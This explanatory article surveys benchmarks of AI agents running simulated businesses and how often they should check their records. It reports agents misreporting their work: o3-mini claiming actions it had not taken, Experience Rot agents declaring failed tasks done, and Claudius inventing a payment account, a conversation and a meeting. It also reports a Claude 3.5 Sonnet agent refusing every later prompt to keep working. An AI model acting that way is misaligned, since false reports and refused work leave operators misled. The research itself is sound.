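An AI agent may make a bad decision because it misread the situation, or because it understood the situation and still chose badly. Checking its records against evidence can help only if it misread the situation. To find out what goes wrong, researchers have had agents run businesses in simulations that span months of simulated time. They can't see an agent's beliefs, so they infer them from what it writes and does.

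### An order that had not arrived

Andon Labs, which later ran the Project Vend shop with Anthropic, built an early test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). It gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent researched products, ordered them from suppliers by email and set prices. A second agent acted as a human helper, moving goods from storage into the machine and collecting the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

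The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered about 18 simulated days and went wrong in stages:

1. The agent ordered goods and assumed they had arrived when they were still on their way.
2. It told the helper to put them in the machine, and the helper reported errors because the goods were not in storage.
3. The agent took this for a system failure and looked for a support team, which did not exist. It also wrongly thought that the business would fail after ten days without sales.
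4. It announced that it had closed the business.
5. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.
6. It refused every later prompt to continue, writing that "the business is dead". By its own count, it still had $476.

Backlund and Petersson found that the models usually failed by treating goods as delivered as soon as the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation came. But the agent started work in the morning, and the goods could arrive later in the day. The first mistake was therefore only a few hours old when it began to do damage, and it would have corrected itself once the goods arrived. The agent only needed to wait for the email announcing the delivery or check the storage again that evening.

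The worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same assumption. The agent later began describing actions instead of taking them. For about 1,300 messages it failed to use its tools properly and repeatedly wrote that it was moving on to the next day when it was not.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and correctly found that the goods were not there. It did not check again after they came, so it went on believing that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day and cut its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second.

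At least one agent recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages later it reread an email about a delivery, which had been in its inbox for much of that time. The agent noticed from the date that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine, which explained the failure. It then restocked and made some sales.

These models are now old, and the successful runs show they could do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

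### Did the agents run out of memory?

Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word), along with anything it looked up in its notes. Backlund and Petersson asked whether the agents failed because this window had filled up. They compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its window filled:

| Model | Sales stopped | Window filled |
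|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 71 | Day 57 |
| GPT-4o | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 50 | Day 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 35 | Day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 15 | Day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that input length alone could not explain the failures. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst results are identical, so its row may describe a single run.

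Even a high correlation would not show that a full window causes failure, because a model that does little each day takes longer to fill its window and also gets through more days before it reaches the message limit. Haiku stopped selling an average of 24 days before its window filled, which is better evidence against this cause. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than those with smaller ones.

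So an agent can fail long before its context window is full. The comparison doesn't rule out that some agents failed later because an important fact had dropped out of the window. Notes can restore a lost fact only if the agent rereads them. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of sales and stock but never reread them.

### A payment account that did not exist

Claudius, the agent that ran a real shop in Project Vend, acted on things that had never been true. During the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic found that it had for a time told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented. A bank reconciliation would expose this mistake when the money from recorded sales did not arrive, but by then some customers might already have sent money to the wrong place.

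Claudius also invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It later recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had not taken place. An agent that reread those notes would have found support for a false belief, because Claudius had both made the mistake and written the notes.

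Many of Claudius's other errors did not depend on a false record. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and did not change the price when a customer pointed this out. It agreed that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost all its customers were employees, and announced that it would end its discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

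These examples show that correcting an agent's facts may not change what it does. They come from the first phase, a single run of the shop with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which isn't enough to establish how often each type of error occurs.

### What stronger models still get wrong

According to *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Andon Labs followed its first benchmark with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. Fan, Shen and colleagues object that language models still play the suppliers, so luck affects the results and an agent can manipulate the suppliers' replies. In their own test, fixed rules decide every price and a language model only writes the messages.

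Each agent in E-Commerce Bench starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online shops for 365 days. Fan and colleagues tested 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finishing with an average of ¥1.43 million, and agents avoided bankruptcy for the full year in 80 of the 90 runs. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models were among those tested.

The strongest models can therefore keep a business going for a simulated year, but some still fail to compare an order with what arrives. In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each, and a dishonest supplier sent 103. The agent had paid ¥5,264 for the 47 missing packs. The arrival notice gave only the number delivered, and the agent never compared its stock with its orders. Matching the purchase order with the delivery would have exposed the shortage. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with dishonest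 suppliers during the year.

An agent can also check a record and draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5.5 bought 12 phones from another dishonest supplier and, before ordering 20 more, looked up how many phones customers had returned. It had sold four and none had come back, so it told the supplier that the phones had a "clean return history". This was true, but returns take three to seven days, and the four buyers had not had time to send theirs back. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones sold from that batch. The agent needed to work out how many returns to expect by the time it checked.

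Overdrafts are harder to blame on missing information. Sales revenue in the simulation went into a separate wallet, and the agent had to move it to the bank account used to pay bills. Agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those mornings the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. A transfer took ten simulated minutes. One tool showed both balances, and the system warned agents when the bank account could no longer cover the day's running costs.

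Most models also failed to use prices they had already negotiated. If a supplier has sold an item for ¥100, an agent should try not to pay ¥110 next time. Yet 16 of the 18 models overpaid on repeat orders by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. Fan and colleagues could not tell whether the lower price had dropped out of the agent's context or the agent had remembered it without using it in the negotiation. Agents could store up to 20 notes in a memory that never dropped out, but they used it in only 2.1 per cent of their tool calls.

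*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in another simulated online shop from Alibaba. It tested eight models, each with two sets of agent software, over 365 days. The best combination finished with 27.3 per cent of the average assets of three people who had never run an online business. A simple program did better than six of the 16 combinations. It checked the shop every day, removed products that had stopped selling or had supply problems, and used a market report to replace them.

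Two of the agents acted on false beliefs that they had stored. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing its weaker products would send more customers to the others, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulation each product has its own demand, so removing one does not send customers to the rest. The model used its memory tool often, 261 times over three runs, and marked its ideas as validated or rejected.

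Exposing this error required an experiment, such as restoring some products and seeing whether sales of the others fell. A stock count could not have exposed it, because the agent could have listed every product and price correctly and still been wrong about how customers behave.

The other agent, running on Qwen3.7-Max, had a simpler fact wrong. On day 282 it misremembered the end of the simulation as day 285, and stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left. It found the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Comparing its note with the original instructions might have revealed the mistake sooner, if the instructions were still available and gave the end date.

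Other agents did less as the year went on. With the simpler of the two sets of software, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68 per cent of its decision periods early in the year and 23 per cent later. Checks for supplier problems rose from 14 to 34 per cent of the actions it did take, while it did little to find new products or change prices. The extra checking did not help the agent, which seldom acted on its own initiative. Shi and colleagues took these cases from individual runs, so the cases show how agents fail but not how often.

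### Why contrary evidence may not correct a belief

A failed action should make an agent doubt its beliefs, but how much depends on how sure it was to begin with. Suppose an agent running the vending business has ordered 100 cans for today. It tells a helper to fill the machine, and the command fails. Without cans the command always fails, and with cans it fails 2 per cent of the time because of a software fault. If the agent was 95 per cent sure that the cans had arrived, Bayes' rule gives the chance that they have not:

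(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72

A more confident agent would draw a different conclusion from the same failure:

| Confidence beforehand that the cans had arrived | Chance, after the failure, that they have not |
|---|---|
| 95% | 72% |
| 99% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

An agent that writes "100 cans delivered" in its notes on the expected date leaves out that the delivery was unconfirmed. If the cans are missing when it rereads the note, it has no reason to doubt that they arrived, so it will look for a fault in the machine or blame the supplier. The note "delivery expected today, not yet confirmed" would have led it to the right explanation.

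Trying the same command again a minute later reveals little, because either cause would probably still be there. Looking in the storeroom once would show which cause is the real one, since a software fault would not make the cans disappear. Yet agents do retry blindly, and in the benchmark STT-Arena, one that was acting on an outdated state of the world did so more than 20 times.

Researchers who study embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, use the term "belief inertia" for this tendency to keep an earlier belief when new observations contradict it. In a business, a false belief can also stop the agent from making the observations that would correct it, as happens when phantom stock prevents reordering. Similarly, in one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods.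 An agent that stops trying to sell will see few sales, which seems to confirm that it was right to give up.

STALE, a benchmark on outdated memories, shows that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to apply the new fact. For example, an agent could correctly note that its supplier now charges $1.20 a can but still work out its selling price from the old cost of $1.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong order

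Most business simulations report only how much money the agent made, so they can't separate false beliefs from bad decisions. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces one that can. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost down. Customers want about 20 units a week. Sea freight takes three weeks or more and costs about $4 a unit. Air freight arrives within a week and costs $15 a unit, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of demand the importer can't meet costs $20, and each unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week.

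Six hidden factors can disrupt the business, and the agent has to infer their condition from weekly signs:

| Factor | Possible trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A seasonal rise or a lasting fall | Sales and a forecast, both inexact |
| Supplier | It stops shipping goods | A scorecard that is one grade too favourable |
| Freight market | Shipping rates rise to four times the normal level | An inexact price index |
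| Port | Congestion holds up every arrival | The number of days ships wait |
| Quality | About 6 per cent of units are defective | An inspection result of accept, marginal or reject |
| Canal | A closure delays or diverts ships | Ship counts that look the same at first in a closure and a false alarm |

The agent must explain its reasoning in writing each week before the simulation moves on. A separate language model reads these explanations and lists which of the six factors the agent regards as a current problem. Deb and Krishnan then compare that list with the factors that are actually problems at that point.

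They also compare the agent's costs with those of two programs. The cheaper program to build ignores every warning sign. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level:

S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the average weekly demand (20), L is the number of weeks to cover (4), σ is the usual variation in weekly demand (4), and z sets the amount of safety stock (1.67). The result is 80 + 13, or about 93 units.

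The other program gets the same observations as the agent and has no access to the hidden factors, so better observations can't explain why an agent does worse. It keeps a probability for each possible condition of each factor and updates it every week with Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders and other actions in each, and picks the cheapest. Its one advantage is that it has the true probabilities that trouble will start, continue or end, while the agent gets only a description in words.

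The agent's skill score shows how much of the gap between the two programs it closes:

skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple program − cost of Bayesian program)

In one simulation, costs were $9,101 for the simple program, $6,932 for the Bayesian program and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26. An agent that does worse than the simple program gets a negative score.

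Deb and Krishnan ran four models on the same 50 simulations, which contained 283 periods of trouble:

| Model | Periods of trouble detected | Average skill | Simulations in which it beat the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week the problems began. Grok and DeepSeek were slightly faster than the other two, but on average they would have done better by ignoring the signs and following a fixed rule.

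In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 did too little about a congested port. The congestion lasted from week 17 to week 24, while demand was rising. The agent identified the problem early and skipped an order, hoping conditions would improve. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. An order by sea that week would have arrived at about the time the port cleared.

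DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea when 117 were already on the way. Together, the sea orders and the goods in transit came to almost ten weeks of normal demand. The importer still had to pay for the extra stock after the canal reopened.

Deb and Krishnan say that neither run contains a detection error. This is true of the six factors, but Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong about when its goods would become available. It named the right problem but misjudged the consequences, treating units stuck at the port as stock it could soon sell, much as the vending agents treated undelivered goods as delivered.

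The detection score is also generous because it ignores false alarms. A model that named all six factors every week would be credited with detecting every problem immediately. Some of the costly overreactions by Grok and DeepSeek could therefore have been responses to problems that did not exist. This is less likely for Claude Sonnet 5, because in the simulations where it lost to the simple program, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with real disruption.

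### Why the worst weeks are hard to interpret

Deb and Krishnan also counted how often the importer ran out of stock in weeks when the agent had correctly identified a problem. In the simulations with long periods of port congestion and higher demand, this happened in 34 to 43 per cent of those weeks, depending on the model. That doesn't necessarily mean the agents knew what to do and failed to do it.

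The researchers warn against this reading. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had identified a problem than in weeks when they had missed one:

| Model | Out of stock, problem identified | Out of stock, problem missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% of 515 weeks | 19% of 162 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% of 502 weeks | 14% of 175 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% of 469 weeks | 11% of 208 weeks |
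| Grok 4.5 | 24% of 544 weeks | 12% of 133 weeks |

Severe trouble is easier to notice and harder to withstand, so the weeks with a correct diagnosis tend to be the worst ones, even though the diagnosis doesn't cause the shortages. Sea freight also takes at least three weeks, so a shortage may result from an order the agent placed before the trouble began.

The measure also does not detect agents that avoid shortages by spending too much. Grok had the lowest rate of shortages in these weeks but a negative skill score, so Deb and Krishnan do not use the rate to rank the models. Each model ran only once on each simulation, so the scores for individual simulations are also uncertain, although the differences in average skill are large.

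Agents could buy a $25 audit of the usual supplier and a $30 briefing on the canal, each of which revealed the true condition of its subject. Deb and Krishnan say that models differed in how often they bought these checks but give no counts, so readers cannot tell whether the agents with negative scores bought too few. The Bayesian program never bought either check, yet the models fell short of the standard it set, so an agent could do well in this simulation without paying for more evidence.

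### How much could a better record fix?

Multiplying STOCKTAKE's rates in the last table by the number of weeks gives roughly 650 shortages across the four models in weeks when the business had real problems. In about 94 of them, or 14 per cent, the agent had identified none of that week's problems. If better information helped only in those weeks, it could have prevented at most one shortage in seven.

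The true share could be higher, because a week counts as correctly diagnosed if the agent named just one of several problems, and some shortages began with a mistake weeks earlier. It could be lower, because an agent that learned of a problem might still respond badly. The estimate also leaves out money wasted on unnecessary stock and air freight.

STOCKTAKE also gives agents unusually good records. Every week they receive an accurate stock count, a list of the goods in transit and a breakdown of their costs. The vending agents had to find out for themselves whether an order had arrived, and often didn't. The 14 per cent is therefore an estimate of what better information could add when the stock record is already right. We can learn little from it about an agent whose own notes are false.

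E-Commerce Bench comes closer to that situation, because its agents have to look up their stock and keep their own notes. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the 90 runs contained each of several errors. The last column is a judgement about whether a better record would have helped:

| Error | Runs | Could a better record help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the same item at least twice from a fraudulent supplier | 38 | Often, if it listed shortages and returns by supplier |
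| Clearly overpaid on repeat orders | 44 of 88 | Often, if the agent used the lowest earlier price when it negotiated |
| Accepted a supplier's opening price | 58 | Rarely, because the agent only had to ask for less |
| Overdrew the bank account when the wallet could have covered it | 10 | Rarely, because one tool already showed both balances |

These counts can't be added up to give a share of failures, because one run may contain all four errors and some errors cost far more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18 per cent of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers and still made the most money.

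Shi and colleagues found that agents finished with 53 per cent more assets, on average, when they used software with built-in tools for memory, planning and writing code than when they used the simpler software. But the simpler software also let agents keep notes, and the two versions differed in several ways, so better memory may account for only part of the gain.

A direct test would run the same agent twice in the same simulation, once relying on its own notes and once with the simulator correcting every false statement in them each morning. The difference in profit would show how much the false records cost, and any remaining gap between the corrected run and a good reference program would come from the agent's decisions. None of these studies ran such a test. Until someone does, the evidence supports both checking an agent's records and testing what it does when they are right.

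## How often should an agent check its records?

A check takes time and money, but a false record can do damage every day until somebody finds it. The best interval between checks balances the resources they use against the damage they prevent.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose each check costs K dollars, an average of r errors arise each day, and each error costs c dollars a day until a check finds it. The owner checks every T days, and each check finds every error.

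The checks cost K/T a day. An error is equally likely to arise at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 days and costs cT/2. With r errors a day, the total is

daily cost = K/T + crT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + cr/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(cr))

Suppose, for illustration, that a check in the vending business takes an employee six minutes at $20 an hour, so K is $2. Suppose also that an error arises once in ten days on average (r = 0.1) and leaves the machine empty, which loses $4 of profit a day. The interval between checks is then √(4 ÷ 0.4), or about 3.2 days.

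| Days between checks | Checks, per day | Errors, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| 3.2 | $0.63 | $0.63 | $1.26 |
| 7 | $0.29 | $1.40 | $1.69 |
| 30 | $0.07 | $6.00 | $6.07 |

Rough estimates of K, r and c are good enough, because the total cost changes slowly near its lowest point. An owner who checks twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, pays only 25 per cent more. The formula overstates the cost of very long intervals here, since a second error can't empty a machine that is already empty.

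An agent needs a different checking interval for each kind of record. If looking up the bank balance costs the agent one cent, then with the same r and c it should check about every five hours. Counting the cans still costs $2 because a person has to do it. Retailers similarly count fast-selling products more often than slow ones.

### Checks that miss errors

Now suppose each check finds only a share d of the errors that are present. An error waits T/2 days on average for its first check. It takes 1/d checks on average to find it, so it lasts for another 1/d − 1 intervals. The daily cost becomes

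K/T + crT(1/d − 1/2)

If a check finds half the errors, the term in brackets is 1.5, and the best interval falls from 3.2 days to about 1.8. The daily cost rises from $1.26 to $2.19. A check that found every error would be worth up to $6, three times the price of one that finds half, because at that price the daily cost would also be $2.19.

The shorter interval helps only if each new check has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If the check always misses the same half of the errors, those will remain until somebody uses a different kind of check, however often this one is repeated. The errors it can find arise at a rate of 0.05 a day, and the best interval for those is about 4.5 days, longer than before.

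### When a trigger beats a calendar

Instead of checking on fixed days, the owner can wait for a sign of trouble, such as a day without sales. Suppose false alarms occur at a rate of f a day, and a real error goes on for D days before the sign appears. Each alarm leads to one check, so

daily cost = fK + r(K + cD)

A machine that normally sells four cans a day has about a 2 per cent chance of selling none while it is in stock. If it runs out partway through a day, the next day will be the first full day without sales, so D is about 1.5 days. The daily cost is 0.02 × $2 + 0.1 × ($2 + $6), or $0.84, a third less than with the best calendar schedule. The trigger would remain cheaper as long as D stayed below about 2.6 days.

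For a product that sells one can a week, this trigger takes about three weeks, so a calendar will usually find the error first. Other errors give no sign at all. If a quarter of the errors were silent, the owner would also need a scheduled check for those, about every 6.3 days. The trigger and the calendar together would cost about $1.27 a day, so the saving would disappear. (This slightly overstates the cost, because a scheduled check would sometimes find an error before the trigger did.)

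Triggered checks therefore suit errors that quickly produce evidence that is easy to monitor and rarely misleading. Scheduled checks are safer when a false belief stops the evidence from appearing, as it did for the MerchantBench agent that gave up on its shop.

### Do agents check without being told?

If agents checked their records at sensible times by themselves, they would need neither a fixed schedule nor a trigger. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by changing agents' software tools without telling them.

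The researchers built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar required an agent to list an event's invitees under "attendees", and the other under "guests". An agent completed one task and then received a similar one, sometimes after the service had switched versions. The service still accepted requests in the old form but ignored the part it didn't recognise. An agent that kept writing "attendees" after the calendar had switched to "guests" would create an event with no invitees and receive the same confirmation as for a correct request.

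The experiment tested six models. Some runs had complete documentation, which the agent could search at any time. In others the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

| Documentation | Success with no experience | With current experience | With out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

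Agents without experience searched the documentation before acting in every run where they could not find the field names elsewhere. They searched in 70 per cent of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched in at most 6 per cent of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the tool's current definition and used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

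With complete documentation, agents ended 347 of the 348 failed runs by telling the user that they had done the task, so an owner who waited for an agent to report a problem would have learned of only one failure.

As the number of earlier tasks rose from one to three to ten, the agent's success rate after a change fell from 46 to 33 to 26 per cent, and the share of runs in which it searched first fell from 4 per cent to zero. Ten successes in a row justify some extra confidence, but by the arithmetic auditors use for a sample with no errors, they are still compatible with a change before one task in every four.

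Xu and colleagues then tried adding an instruction to the final task:

| Instruction | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading the documentation worked only if it contained the answer, whereas reading back the result showed the agent what the service had actually stored. This extra safety required more calls to the model. With complete documentation, agents told to read back the result averaged 6.5 calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was current. With incomplete documentation, the averages were 10.6 and 3.1.

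Where an instruction appeared mattered as much as what it said. When the researchers put the instruction to read the documentation in the general instructions at the start, agents followed it in 98 per cent of the earlier tasks but only 4 per cent of the final ones. Success fell to 29 per cent, below the level with no instruction. Adding version numbers and announcing that the service had changed raised success only to 50 per cent. A company that writes "always verify your records" at the top of an agent's instructions should therefore not expect the agent to keep doing so. It would do better to have the surrounding software repeat the instruction whenever a check is due.

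Agents also copied checking habits from examples. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier task with one they had written that included a step to read back the result, agents read back their next result in 84 per cent of runs and succeeded in 88 per cent.

The services in this experiment were small and artificial. Each changed in only one respect, and the researchers deliberately made the changes silent. Many real services would reject an outdated request with an error message, which would prompt the agent to check its records. All six models ran in simple software with no checking steps of its own.

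A tight budget may further discourage checking. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a memory containing an outdated rule. Agents that could use two of their six actions for verification rarely looked at the source record, while those that could use four looked at it in 88.7 per cent of cases.

### Closing the books in a simulated company

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) gave agents a longer test, EnterpriseArena. Each agent acted as chief financial officer of a simulated lending company for 132 months and had to keep the company's cash from falling below zero. Each month, it could make up to 20 tool calls, for example to verify the company's cash or forecast the market. It could also take one action a month, such as raising money or closing the books, which brings the company's accounts up to date. Two experienced finance professionals worked through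 the same simulation.

| | Share of actions spent closing the books | Share of months with no action | Share of runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 94.3% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 58.4% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 69.5% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.1% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 94.8% | 20% |

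The eleven models in the test spent an average of about 12.5 per cent of their actions closing the books. Agents could take only one action a month, and closing the books used it up. But most agents took no action in most months, so they could have closed the books in those months without giving up anything else. The limit on tool calls wasn't the obstacle either, since no model averaged more than five calls a month.

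GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month and then relied on increasingly old data until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B used its forecasting tools heavily, but it formed an optimistic plan without checking the company's own records, and its repeated forecasts reinforced that plan. It put off raising money until it was almost too late. Closing the books would have meant comparing the plan with the company's actual position.

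The results don't show that closing the books improved survival. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them almost as often as Qwen3.5-9B but survived far less often. The professionals also raised much more money than any model, $207 million on average, and built up most of their reserves before conditions worsened. There were only two professionals, and their success could owe more to raising so much money early than to closing the books regularly. A revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four kinds of agent software, and reports that only 15.4 per cent of runs survived to the end.

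### Checking when the doubt matters

A fixed schedule checks every fact equally often, no matter how much depends on it. ERRAND, which Wu and colleagues designed for agents with a limited number of actions, instead estimates how uncertain each stored fact is and how useful it would be to resolve that uncertainty.

ERRAND keeps a probability, q, that each fact is no longer true. Suppose true facts become false at a rate λ and false ones become true again at a rate μ. If the agent sees no new evidence for a time Δ, the probability moves from q to

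q∞ + (q − q∞)e^(−(λ + μ)Δ), where q∞ = λ ÷ (λ + μ)

Some of the facts in the researchers' test had λ = 0.002 and μ = 0.0025 per step, where a step is one action by the agent. The formula then gives the following doubt about a fact that the agent has just confirmed:

| Steps since the last evidence | Chance that the fact is now false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 44% |

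The doubt levels off at 44 per cent because some facts change back. A road may close and reopen, for instance, so an old note about it may still be right.

A check has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a vending agent has a note that a nearby supplier has cans in stock. If the agent sends a driver and the supplier has none, the machine stays empty for three more days and loses $12. If the agent ignores the note when it is true, it pays $4 more for cans elsewhere. In general, if ℓ is the loss from using a false fact and g is the gain from using a true one, ERRAND values the check at

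the smaller of q × ℓ and (1 − q) × g

A check might save the $12 when the note is probably true, so the agent would otherwise use it, or recover the $4 when the note is probably false, so the agent would otherwise ignore it.

| Chance that the note is false | Value of a check |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 5% | $0.60 |
| 25% | $3.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 |
| 95% | $0.20 |
| 100% | $0 |

A check is most valuable when the chance that the note is false is g ÷ (g + ℓ), here 25 per cent. A $2 check is worth making only when that chance is between 17 and 50 per cent. At the rates in the earlier table, the chance reaches 17 per cent about 100 steps after a check. With no other evidence, the rule would therefore amount to a fixed schedule, with a check about every 100 steps.

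However, ordinary work often supplies other evidence. Whenever a task takes the agent past something it has a note about, ERRAND compares what the agent sees with the note and updates the probability without a separate check. For example, a vending agent learns a supplier's current price when it buys from them. Notes on frequently used facts therefore stay current, and the agent can save separate checks for the rest.

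ERRAND chooses among possible checks by scoring each one. The score is the check's value multiplied by how often the agent uses the fact and by how long the answer is likely to stay useful, then divided by the number of actions the check would take. ERRAND makes the check only if its score exceeds a threshold, which rises when the agent is using up its budget for checks and falls when it isn't. The scheduling uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it needs no calls to a language model.

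### How well ERRAND worked

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a scripted world where an agent travelled between sites and fetched objects. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, and started with 26 true facts. Over 2,000 steps, paths closed, access rules changed and prices moved without notice. An agent that never checked its facts succeeded on 85.8 per cent of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, and on 6.3 per cent of the steps that relied on one that had changed.

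The researchers then allowed up to 12 checking actions per 100 steps and compared different ways of using them:

| Method | Success on all relevant steps | Success on steps that used a stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 57.8% |
| Check the most doubtful fact whenever possible | 61.9% | 56.0% |
| Check on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| Check at random | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Never check | 51.1% | 48.9% |

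ERRAND and the fixed schedule spent almost the same share of steps on checks, so the ten-point difference in overall success came mainly from choosing better checks. The difference was much smaller on steps where the agent used a stored fact. On those steps, ERRAND's lead of 1.8 points over eager checking could have been due to chance, but the lead was larger and clearer when more of the agent's work took it away from the busiest sites.

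In one pair of runs, the specification of a part changed at step 641. The eager agent had checked it at step 503 and then spent its budget on other facts. It used the old specification at step 720, and the delivery failed. The agent with ERRAND learned of the change at step 690, when it went to the same place for another reason, and succeeded at step 722.

An agent can check too much as well as too little. With no limit on checks, ERRAND still used only 11.0 per cent of its steps for them. Eager checking used 70.7 per cent and succeeded on 67.4 per cent of the relevant steps, a lower rate than ERRAND achieved when checks were limited.

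Knowing exactly which facts were false was not enough either. The researchers gave one agent that information without requiring it to check, and hid the false facts from it. The agent succeeded 70.9 per cent of the time when it used a fact, but only 53.8 per cent overall, since hiding a false price doesn't tell the agent the new one.

A second scripted world tested calendars more directly. One agent checked each type of fact on a schedule based on published estimates of how long such facts last. The researchers then made the facts change faster:

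| Speed of change | ERRAND | Eager checking | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 69.7% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Five times as fast | 68.7% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Ten times as fast | 67.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% |

The calendar was nearly as good as ERRAND only while its estimates were right, and the interval formula has the same weakness. If the vending owner plans for one error every ten days but one occurs every day, checking every 3.2 days will cost $6.96 a day, while a better interval would cost $4 a day. An owner who uses a calendar should therefore record how many errors each check finds and shorten the interval if the number rises.

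ERRAND also depends on the quality of its own estimates. When the researchers made it treat confirmations and contradictions alike, its success fell by 13 points, the largest drop from any change they made to it. With a model half the size, its lead over eager checking shrank from 10 points to 2.1. The researchers also gave the agent its facts at the start and did not test notes that an agent writes for itself. In the test environment, a check at the right site reliably showed whether a record was correct, but a hurried stock count is less reliable.

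### Reconciling with the agent's own log

Many agents rewrite their notes as they go, and each rewrite can introduce an error. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of "I like mild spicy food", which might become "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food". Their proposed design, SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), keeps a permanent log of the agent's original observations and periodically corrects the notes against it.

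The paper includes a theorem about how far the notes can drift. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewritings is at most Tε. If the agent reconciles its notes with the log every N rewritings, the total stays below about Nε however long the agent runs, because errors can build up only between reconciliations. For example, if each daily rewriting can add an error of up to one can to the recorded stock, the record could be 100 cans out after 100 days. With a reconciliation every seven days, it could be at most seven cans out, plus any error that the reconciliation failed to remove.

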